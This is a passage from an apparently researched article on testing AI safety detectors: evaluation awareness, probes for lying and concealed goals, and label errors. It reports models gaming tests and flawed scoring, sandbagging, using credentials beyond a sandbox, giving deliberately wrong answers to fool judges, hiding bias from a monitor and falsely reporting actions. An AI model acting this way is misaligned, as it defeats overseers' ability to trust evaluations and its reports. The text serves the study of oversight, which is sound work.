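A drop of this size would make a clean result weaker evidence that a model doesn't take shortcuts. A model that takes the shortcut in 34% of runs has a 1.6% chance of getting through ten independent runs without taking it. At 7%, the chance is 48%. Ten clean runs would therefore be strong evidence that a model's rate is zero rather than 34%, but would only about halve the odds that its rate is 7% rather than zero.

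The author calls the result very tentative, and chose the wording change that had looked most revealing in earlier work. The line may also have worked by suggesting that conduct matters more than the score, since it tells the model that somebody is measuring its behaviour. A model might act on that suggestion regardless of whether it took the situation to be real. Testing a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark would help to separate the two explanations. The model may also have recognised some of the unlabelled runs as tests, so 34% could be lower than the rate in real use.

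Some further observations fit the worrying interpretation. On a set of honeypots that peralice is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, the lowest rate, and Opus 5.5 had the next lowest at about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unplanned flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them by moving work outside the part of the program that was scored and tailoring its solution to the test data. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, except when the task is recognisably a honeypot. One ordinary task is weak evidence for this, although it is the right kind of control.

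Models can improve on a test for reasons other than recognising it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from the rest of a computer system. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

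Yet Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox in only 3.3% of the scenarios, while Mythos 5.1 broke out six times as often. Their awareness scores on the audit transcripts were almost the same (36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1), so a difference in awareness probably doesn't explain the gap. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the audit and the sandbox used different scenarios.

Other developers report the same trend. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, when they have less reason to expect a test.

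### A model that marks the tests it recognises

If a detector could identify when a model recognises a test without saying so, testers could discard those runs. To check such a detector, researchers need to know whether the model recognised each prompt as a test, which they can't learn from the usual labels. The model's answer when asked later may not match what it recognised at the time. Remarks in its reasoning show only the awareness it states. The origin of a prompt shows whether it came from a test, but a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or the reverse.

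Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply the missing label. They generated 164,470 fictional documents about a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models add the section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on these documents. When a system prompt identified the trained model as an X100, it began to follow the rule.

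At this stage the model also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to add the sign. The researchers had another model remove these passages from the reasoning while leaving the answers nearly unchanged. They trained the organism on the edited versions, and then on pairs of edited and original versions to teach it to prefer the edited ones. They intended the finished organism to leave evaluations out of its reasoning but still add the sign to its answer.

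#### What the marker tracks

With the X100 system prompt, the organism marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14.8% of its answers on WildChat, a set of real conversations. Adding a statement to the system prompt that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried it. Adding a statement that it was an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 94.3%. Whether the organism adds the marker therefore depends on what it is told about being evaluated, and not only on the format of the question.

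On its own, however, the organism mainly detected exam-like formats. Its marker tended to appear on prompts that the original model had called test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but showed no such tendency on prompts where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its conduct (−0.09). This second kind of suspicion is the one that would spoil a test for a hidden goal. In simulated agent tasks, the marker was rare even when the researchers told the organism that it was being evaluated, so a missing marker there doesn't show a lack of awareness. The organism's silence was also incomplete, as its reasoning still mentioned test questions in 17% of MMLU answers, down from 34.5% for the original model.

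#### Which methods found it

The researchers then tried to predict the marker from activations that came before it. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the section sign meant. They tried ten linear probes, trained either on paired prompts such as "you are talking to a real user" and its opposite, or on reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test. They also tried 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation pushes the model towards and adds up those related to evaluation. The last method was the Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer.

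The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, using readings taken just before the organism began its reasoning. BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the next two datasets contain prompts for studying evaluation awareness.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best Jacobian Lens version | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
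| Best Activation Oracle version | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of the three methods succeeded reliably. All were close to chance on Triggers, and the probe was also close to chance on EvalAwareBench. The good scores on BBH are suspect because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. One probe scored 0.931 on BBH but 0.477 on WildChat. Picking the best version of a method after seeing the results also inflates its score. When the researchers switched off the Activation Oracle's special training, the best of the same 18 ways of reading the plain model scored 0.580, not far below the oracle's 0.632.

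The methods may have failed because they are poor at reading awareness, or because the marker doesn't measure the awareness they were built to read. In the first case, fine-tuning the organism may have changed its activations so that the probes no longer fit them, as happened to Duan's monitors. In the second, the organism may have learned a partly separate rule that links exam formats to the section sign. The experiment used only one organism, built from one model, and can't show which explanation is right. It does show that a tester shouldn't assume that an off-the-shelf awareness detector works.

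### Testing a detector by changing the model

Steering means changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues steered the organism along the direction in activation space used by one of their probes. On WildChat, the marker rate rose from 14.8% to 37.5% when they steered towards evaluation and fell to 0.9% when they steered towards deployment. But as a detector on the same dataset, read just before the reasoning, that direction scored 0.477, no better than chance. So a probe's direction can be useful for steering a behaviour even if the probe can't tell when that behaviour will occur.

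Steering could reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested, without anyone having to detect that awareness in each run. Hua and colleagues tried this on an earlier model organism that writes an optional kind of annotation in its code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment reduced the annotations. If steering makes a suspect model pursue a goal that it hadn't shown before, that is fairly strong evidence that the goal was already there, provided that equally strong steering in random directions doesn't produce the same behaviour. If no new goal appears, the result means little until the tester has shown that the steering overcomes test awareness in a comparable model.

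Donnelly and colleagues' organism shows why that check is needed. Steering towards deployment reduced the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 0.2%, but on MMLU, which is much more obviously a test, the organism still marked 90.6% of its answers.

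## What a probe has learned to detect

Some of the high scores on BBH in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment may have come from a single word at the start of each prompt. Any probe can have this problem. Researchers name a probe after the property they meant to label, but the probe learns whatever difference between the training examples best predicts the labels.

A tester might take a successful probe as support for any of four claims, which need different evidence.

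| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | The probe predicts the labels of new examples, and does so better than it could predict random labels |
| The model uses the information | Changing it in the activations changes what the model does |
| The probe detects the named property, not something that usually accompanies it | The probe beats methods that see only the text, and still works on examples where the usual accompaniments are missing |
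| The property is the one that matters | An argument that connects the property to the harm the tester fears, including cases where one occurs without the other |

Researchers can train a probe to detect lies using statements from a model that they sometimes instruct to lie. The probe may separate lies from honest statements using information in the activations that the model itself doesn't use. It may also be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lying. Even a perfect lie detector will miss a model that does harm without lying.

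Early probing research was mostly about the first claim. Barez and colleagues write that it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract features such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. They often could, but a model may represent the length of a sentence without using it.

### Random labels

A linear probe on a layer with 4,000 activations has 4,001 adjustable numbers. It can almost always separate up to 4,001 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, but if the same words appear in training and testing, a probe can still score well by memorising the label that goes with each word.

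In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label belongs to which word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 60%. The simpler probe's result is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

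If a probe is about as accurate on random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy may come from its own capacity to memorise. Much higher accuracy on the real labels is evidence only that the activations contain something related to those labels. A probe that detects the instruction to lie, rather than lying itself, would also be much more accurate on the real labels, because random labels have no connection to the instruction.

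### What the text alone gives away

Researchers test whether a probe adds anything to what a reader could see by comparing it with a method that has no access to the activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this with a logic test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions, but only half were valid. The other half each differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

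The arguments had 30 logical structures. The researchers trained a probe on 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. A method based on the words shared by the premises and the conclusion scored 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder scored 0.642.

A probe on the model's activations, used to detect whether a conclusion followed from its premises, still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from the plausibility of the conclusion itself, which the model could judge without doing any logic. The probe scored 0.933 without the premises on conclusions altered by negation. On conclusions altered by swapping roles, as when "A trained B" becomes "B trained A", it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The role swaps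 are therefore much better evidence that the activations represent logical validity.

Text-only methods can also beat probes. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the answer, including its length and format, predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on the activations. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which were easy to see in the text.

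Lies can be easy to recognise from text too. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors on truthful replies and instructed lies from four language models. A detector given only the text of the question and reply had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding activations raised this to about 0.99. The activations therefore added 0.21 for one model and 0.08 for another, although the final scores were nearly the same.

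The strength of the text-only method matters. The research group EleutherAI tested three language models as judges of 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B gave the same reply, that it was sorry but didn't know the answer. The researchers had asked Gemma each question five times beforehand. It had answered half of them correctly every time and the other half wrongly every time, so half of the replies were false. The wording of the replies couldn't help the judges, yet their AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.76. They were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, since a judge's ability to answer a question predicted whether Gemma's reply was false, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

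A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on these conversations would easily beat a method that compared the replies word by word, but it might only have learned which questions are easy. A probe's success is evidence that the activations add information only if the probe beats the text-only method. Even then, a better reader might find in the text what that method missed.

### The model's own output probabilities

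A language model's logits are another source of information, between its text and its activations. Before the model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, which determines the token's probability. In the logic test, the model answers YES if the logit for YES is higher than the logit for NO. The difference between the two is the margin.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, valid and invalid, because every margin was above zero. The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they tended to be higher for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). A higher threshold can therefore help separate the two groups, just as a threshold of 5 would separate a valid conclusion with a margin of 6 from an invalid one with a margin of 4. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on some of the logical structures and applied it to the others, which raised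 accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Advantage of the probe, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model gave worse written answers than the middle one, mainly because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO, but its margins were slightly better.

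Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This fairly describes the logic test, but even the smallest model's gap of 0.076 meant a large difference in errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe was right 89.8% of the time and the adjusted margin 81.0%, so using the probe nearly halved the errors. On a second task, the same model had to judge where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of 0.118. With longer paths, both were close to chance, which suggests that the model hadn't worked out the answer.

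#### Deliberately wrong answers

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) seems to give probes a much larger role. Some models respond to a harmful request with instructions that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to make chemicals that don't exist. Such answers fooled all eight automated judges the researchers tried, so a red-team test could record a successful attack even though the instructions were wrong.

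The researchers checked a deception probe on maths problems rewritten to involve harmful topics. They first found problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, then told it to answer harmful requests safely but dishonestly. If it now got one of these problems wrong, they counted the error as deliberate. They measured the probes by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

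F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The probe's F1 was 96% for QwQ-32B and 73% for Qwen3-32B, but only 14% for Qwen3-8B. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they somewhat overstate the probe's performance.

In another test, the probes flagged over 99% of fake answers to harmful requests and under 5% of answers to ordinary ones. By itself, this is weak evidence of what they detect, because a probe that responded to harmful subjects would do just as well. An experiment with Qwen3-32B makes that explanation less likely. The probe flagged 96% of the fake answers that an automated attack drew out, but classified the model's genuinely harmful answers, given under a different system prompt, as honest. The probe might still have been detecting the instruction to fake, so the researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B to answer harmful maths problems wrongly without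 any such instruction. The probe still separated the model's deliberate errors from its correct answers.

#### Why the two results differ

Villuri and colleagues compare probes with the probabilities behind the model's own one-word answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* compares probes with judges that read only the finished answer, which is often several paragraphs long, and would need expert knowledge to spot the mistakes. No single token's probability in such an answer reveals whether the recipe works.

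Qwen3-0.6B had a strong bias towards YES, but nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead anyone. A model that lies deliberately might assign a high probability to the lie, so moving a threshold might not recover the truth. The logic test also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, while the deception probes worked best on models with 32 billion.

Still, a tester could have found most of the deliberate errors without a probe. When GPT-5 read the written reasoning as well as the answer, its F1 for QwQ-32B was 96%, the same as the probe's. Across eight models, the probe's average F1 was 49% and GPT-5's was 47%. The probe averaged its scores over the reasoning as well as the answer, so it may partly have been detecting a plan that the model had already written down. The probe is much cheaper to run than GPT-5. However, the researchers report that their probes gave no useful signal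 for models whose written reasoning didn't reflect how they reached their answers, which is where many people hope probes will work.

EleutherAI's results also suggest that activations and output probabilities add little to a strong reader. In July 2026, the group entered Aletheia's Quest, a competition to build lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. On the competition's validation data, its best method without internal access had an average AUROC of 0.926, and its best method with access had 0.945. Part of the extra information came from asking the model whether its earlier reply had been accurate and honest, then comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This turns a long answer into something like the one-word answers in the logic test.

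### Changing the activations

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers have to intervene. They can add a multiple of the probe's weights w to the activations h, as in steering, or remove the part of h that lies along w:

new h = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] × w

Removing the probe's direction w from the model's activations h makes w·h zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same score. If the model's behaviour also changes, something later in the network depended on that direction.

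In a study of deliberately wrong answers, researchers steered QwQ-32B along their probe's direction at every token it wrote. On the harmful maths problems, steering one way reduced deliberate errors to 5%, and steering the other way raised them to 96%. The increase alone would be weak evidence, because disturbing a model's activations can make it worse at maths. The decrease is harder to explain as damage, because the damage would have to make the model better at getting the answers right.

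Passing this check shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the probe is a good detector. Donnelly and colleagues steered their organism with a direction that predicted its marker no better than chance. It also doesn't show what the direction represents. If the system prompt told a model to lie, a direction for "follow the system prompt" would also change how often the model lied.

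A probe can fail the check even when the model uses the information the probe detects. The model could hold the same information elsewhere, or the researchers may have intervened too late in the network or too gently. Villuri and colleagues didn't intervene on activations. The model certainly uses the information in their margins, because the margin determines its forced YES-or-NO answer, but the extra information that only their probe could read may have had no effect on the model's behaviour.

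### New types of lie

A probe that detects lying should still work when the lies come about in a different way. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to say whether a statement was true and, in some cases, to deceive the user about it. With the most training data and full access to the activations, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new lies of this type but 0.67 on other types. In one of the other types, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a question, and the model picks a different answer than it normally would. On this type, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

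More training data could make this worse. Beyond about 560 transcripts, the probes kept getting better at detecting instructed lies, but their average performance on other types of lies fell slightly. The researchers think the probes may have been learning features specific to the training lies, including traces of the instruction to lie. EleutherAI's competition probe compared cases in which a model obeyed an instruction to lie with cases in which it stayed honest despite the same instruction, so the instruction couldn't distinguish the two groups.

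#### Probes that reverse

A probe can do worse than guessing. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on 28 sets of examples covering factual lies, secret-keeping, sandbagging and other kinds of deception. Every probe did very well on some sets, but each also scored deceptive examples significantly lower than honest ones on at least one set that differed from its training data.

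A reversed probe, which tends to score honest replies higher than lies, is more dangerous than a useless one. Suppose it flags 2% of lies and 8% of honest replies. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.25, so a flag is evidence of honesty, but a tester who believes the ratio is 30 will take it as strong evidence of a lie. A new threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the probe ranks replies.

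With so many sets, some reversals could be due to chance. A probe with no signal on any of 28 independent sets would have about a 51% chance of at least one significant reversal at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.975²⁸) if the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. All five probes would have one about 3% of the time if their results were independent, which they probably weren't. However, the competition's own baseline probes were also erratic. One scored 0.989 for Qwen on the easier validation set, but 0.480 for Qwen on the harder set and 0.479 for Nemotron on the easier one.

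#### One property or several

A probe may fail on new lies because it learned something that merely accompanied the lies in its training data, or because models represent different kinds of deception differently, so that no single direction covers them all.

Natarajan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B. When they trained and tested a probe on the same set, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that distinguished the two kinds of reply. But the standard probe, which they trained with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive, averaged only 0.689. It showed another reversal on one set of lies told under pressure, where it scored 0.374.

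They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe for each. Using the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but they chose these probes after seeing the results. The single probe that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721, barely better than the standard one. To test whether a probe can be chosen in advance by matching it to the type of deception, they generated new examples of all 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types and ranked in the top three for eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Some probes also did well on many types besides their own. These results are moderate evidence that deception comes in several forms with a common element.

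Some evidence supports the first explanation too. The standard probe flagged many harmless passages of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, after a customer asked whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX. A probe trained on overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest. The standard probe may have been responding to the role, or to the conflict between the role and the answer. The same weakness could cause false alarms when a benign model has odd habits.

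If a probe does well on a new type of lie, that is therefore good evidence that it does not rely on the correlates missing from that type, but little evidence about whether it relies on others. A tester who plans to use a probe to detect a concealed goal would learn more from testing it on a few other concealed goals than on thousands of false statements about geography.

#### Training on a handful of real cases

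Developers may have few realistic positive examples to train a probe on. If a deployed model has misbehaved three times, they have three positive examples and perhaps millions of ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether the extra ordinary examples help or whether training on equal numbers of each kind is better.

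With between one and ten positive examples, using all the negatives was usually better. In spam detection, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives, it raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 and their sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate by 9.3 percentage points. On a test of whether Llama-3.3-70B answers honestly under pressure, with 340 negatives, the gains were 0.055 and 3.4 percentage points. With 50 or more positives, the advantage mostly disappeared. Adding positive examples written by another language model also helped, about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

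The gains didn't carry over fully to new material. When the researchers tried the email probes on text-message spam, training with all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered sensitivity at the 1% rate by 3.1 points. Spam is also a much simpler concept than a hidden goal. A probe trained on a few positive examples could learn something they share by coincidence. If all three of a model's known misdeeds took place in long coding sessions, the probe could learn to recognise those sessions instead of the misdeeds. Adding ordinary coding sessions to the negatives would reduce this risk, but with only three positives, researchers would have no other type of misdeed to test the probe on.

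### Models that mean what they say

A probe could pass all these checks and detect lying almost perfectly, yet lying might not be what the tester should worry about. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harmful model. One knows its behaviour is harmful and hides this, while the other believes its behaviour is good. A lie probe is meant to detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it says. The second kind of model says what it believes when it defends its behaviour, so there is no lie to detect.

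A model that steers every customer towards one company is lying if it says the company's product is better while knowing it is worse. If the model sincerely believes that customers are always better off with that company, the same statement is honest, but customers still get the worse product. In that case, a lie probe should not flag the statement, but the absence of a flag would not show that the model's aims were good.

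Suppose a tester questions models about their aims, using a lie probe that flags 94% of false statements and 3% of sincere ones. If every model with harmful aims lies about them, the likelihood ratio for no flag is 0.06/0.97, and the absence of a flag lowers an initial 10% probability of harmful aims to 0.7%. If half of these models are sincere, the probe flags only 48.5% of them. The ratio is then 0.515/0.97, or 0.53, and the probability falls only to 5.6%. A more accurate lie probe would barely help, since the sincere half would still pass.

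A model that sincerely believes it is doing good might still lie to developers who would otherwise stop it, and a lie probe could catch that. Haralambiev's argument applies most strongly to a model that would openly defend its aims. A tester can sometimes identify such a model by asking what it is trying to achieve and judging whether the answer is acceptable, which a lie probe can't do. But the question has to bring out the harmful belief, and a model may not connect a general question about its values with what it does in a particular situation.

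## Finding models known to have or lack the property

Sensitivity and false-positive rates are calculated from labelled cases, so mistakes in the labels can make them wrong. For example, a researcher might build a model that sincerely believes in its harmful aims, then label its defence of those aims as a lie. If a lie probe correctly does not flag the defence, the researcher will count this as a missed lie.

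### What wrong labels do

Suppose a detector flags 90% of real lies and 5% of honest replies. A researcher tests it on 100 supposed lies, but in 20 of them the model believed what it said. The detector flags 72 of the 80 real lies and 1 of the 20 honest replies, so its measured sensitivity is 73% instead of 90%. A perfect detector would score 80% on this test, because it would flag only the 80 real lies.

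Let s be the true sensitivity and f the true false-positive rate. If a share e of the supposed lies are honest, and a share d of the supposedly honest replies are lies, then:

measured sensitivity = (1 − e) × s + e × f

measured false-positive rate = (1 − d) × f + d × s

Wrong labels among the supposed lies mainly make the absence of a flag look less informative than it is. In the example, they raise the likelihood ratio for no flag from 0.105 to 0.28, but lower the ratio for a flag only from 18 to 14.6. Wrong labels among the supposedly honest replies mainly lower the ratio for a flag. If 5% of those replies are really lies, the measured false-positive rate rises to 9.25% and the ratio for a flag falls from 18 to 9.7.

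These formulas assume that the detector is as likely to flag a mislabelled case as any other case of its true kind. If it isn't, wrong labels can make the detector look better than it is. Suppose the 20 honest replies are role-play, and the detector responds to the style of fiction. It might flag all 20 of them but only 40 of the 80 real lies, so its measured sensitivity would be 60% when its true sensitivity is 50%. A researcher who knows only that at most 20 of the 100 labels are wrong can still calculate a range for the true sensitivity. If the detector flagged 73 of the 100 replies, the range is from 66% (53/80, if 20 are mislabelled and it flagged them all) to 91% (73/80, if 20 are mislabelled and it flagged none of them).

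Label errors of this size may be common. Cooney and colleagues checked Harm Pressure, a dataset of multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects. The user says that a correct answer would help them make a biological weapon, and a model counts as lying if it answers wrongly here but correctly when the question looks harmless. A second model's answer differed from the official one for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies. If every difference meant a wrong label, the detector above would have a measured sensitivity of 61% and false-positive rate of 16%, and its ratio for a flag would appear to be 3.8. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because a lie depends on what the model believes, not on whether the official answer is right, and because the second model is sometimes wrong too.

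Automated judges are another source of error. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which replies were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with a human on 86% of 50 replies (95% confidence interval 76% to 94%).

### Why it is hard to label deception

Smith and colleagues argue that more careful checking won't fix this. Developers most need to detect strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, because a model that plans its deception may also plan to pass behavioural tests. To show that a detector catches strategic deception, researchers need examples that are clearly strategic. But whether an example is strategic depends on what the model believes and wants, which researchers can't determine from its output alone. Most of the examples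 they have collected are ambiguous in this way, so nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception.

Most of the paper defends the claim about existing examples. One reason for doubt is that an apparent deception may be a conditioned reflex. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues compare this to a model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A tester could look for strategy by changing the situation, for example by having Alice show that she already knows the answer. That would give a strategic deceiver a reason to change its approach, but wouldn't alter a reflex.

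Another reason is that the model may be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that everything was secure, but surrounded the answer with narration such as "I snap to attention", so it may have been writing fiction without meaning to fool anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. However, a model may not think about who wrote a prompt until somebody asks.

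A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it stop. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim was false but honest, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it. The researchers think Gemini wasn't only following an instruction, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. This is only moderate evidence, since an instruction to pretend may also suggest that the model can drop the pretence when asked.

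The argument is convincing about strategic deception, but it matters less for some other hidden properties. A backdoor is dangerous even if it is only a reflex, so a researcher can label a backdoored model correctly without knowing its beliefs. Role-play can also do harm, since a trading agent that lies to its manager while playing a character still misleads the manager. A detector that catches such cases is useful, although catching them doesn't show that it would catch a model lying for reasons of its own.

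### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds and think that each helps but none is enough.

Researchers could try to detect any statement that the model believes to be false. They would not have to establish a motive, and such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception. But they would still have to know what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement. A detector of falsehoods could also miss deception by omission. In one example from the dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, a security officer asks which threats to prioritise. The deceptive reply recommends software updates and staff training, without necessarily saying anything false, but leaves out that somebody has just mistakenly sent a sensitive diplomatic email to a journalist.

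A model's written reasoning can provide labels. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, there is usually little doubt about the label, and Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But this method labels a lie honest if the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its replies and writes down its intention in half of those cases. About 5% of the replies labelled honest are then lies. A detector that catches 90% of all lies, with a true false-positive rate of 5%, will have a measured false-positive rate of about 9.5%. A detector with the same true rate that recognises only written plans will have a measured rate of 5%, so it will look better because it misses the lies the model didn't write about.

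Model organisms have a known trained behaviour, but fine-tuning may not have given them the intended belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found that the makers of three had checked only the models' behaviour. The makers of the sandbagging models said their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Even where researchers checked for a belief, it could be unstable. An earlier model, trained to believe its user is a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations where gender mattered.

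Naturally occurring cases avoid artificial training, and agents provide better evidence of belief than chatbots because their actions can contradict their words. The Gemini agent, for example, deleted no emails but reported deleting them. But the behaviour in natural cases has more possible explanations. In one experiment, a model learned through trial and error to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have planned this or acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues suspect a habit because the task was so narrow.

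The last workaround is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they generalise to difficult ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that this works without some difficult cases to test it on, though they don't claim that it will fail. A developer would want that confirmation before delaying a release because of a detector's result. Researchers can at least measure how performance changes between easier and harder cases that they can label. A steady decline would be a reason to expect worse performance on strategic deception, while stable results would be encouraging but not conclusive.

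Natural cases and model organisms with verified beliefs seem the most promising, especially together, since they have different weaknesses. If a detector worked on both, it would be hard to argue that it was only detecting fine-tuning or fiction. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying natural cases despite the difficulties.

### The circularity of verifying a belief

To prove that a model organism is lying, its makers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only use lies that some method can already detect in at least one setting, and those may be easier to detect than the lies they are worried about.

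Cooney and colleagues dealt with this by separating the evidence for the belief from the evidence available to most of their detectors. They kept replies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief but the answer concealed it. They also tested whether some of the beliefs affected behaviour they hadn't trained. One organism, which underperforms on maths questions in English, reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, including hedge-fund interview puzzles with the maths hidden in words. The gender organisms behaved as intended in 60% of new cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100% on such a test, because it can often give a suitable answer without using the belief.

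The circularity would invalidate the method if researchers used the same evidence to label a lie and to detect it. This problem partly applies to one detector that Cooney and colleagues tested, an automated judge that read the models' reasoning, but much less to a probe that reads only activations from the answer. Doctors likewise check a cheap blood test against a biopsy. Both tests detect the disease, but the comparison isn't harmfully circular because they rely on different evidence.

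Researchers will overestimate a probe's sensitivity if they can verify only the lies it catches most easily. Suppose half of all lies leave signs in the model's reasoning, and a probe catches 90% of those lies but only 20% of the rest. Researchers who can verify only the first half will measure a sensitivity of 90%, when the true figure is 55%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio for a flag is 11 instead of 18, so a flag is still good evidence of a lie. The likelihood ratio for no flag is 0.47 instead of 0.105, so the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of honesty than the researchers think. The circularity is therefore mostly a problem for claims that a model is not lying.

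It also makes a detector's failures more informative than its successes. If a detector misses lies that another method can find, it will probably do no better on lies that no method can find. This could be wrong if fine-tuning made the organisms' lies unusually hard to read. Cooney and colleagues ask whether lies that several methods can detect are also easier for another method to detect, which researchers could study directly. If they are, measured sensitivities are too high, and researchers could estimate by how much.

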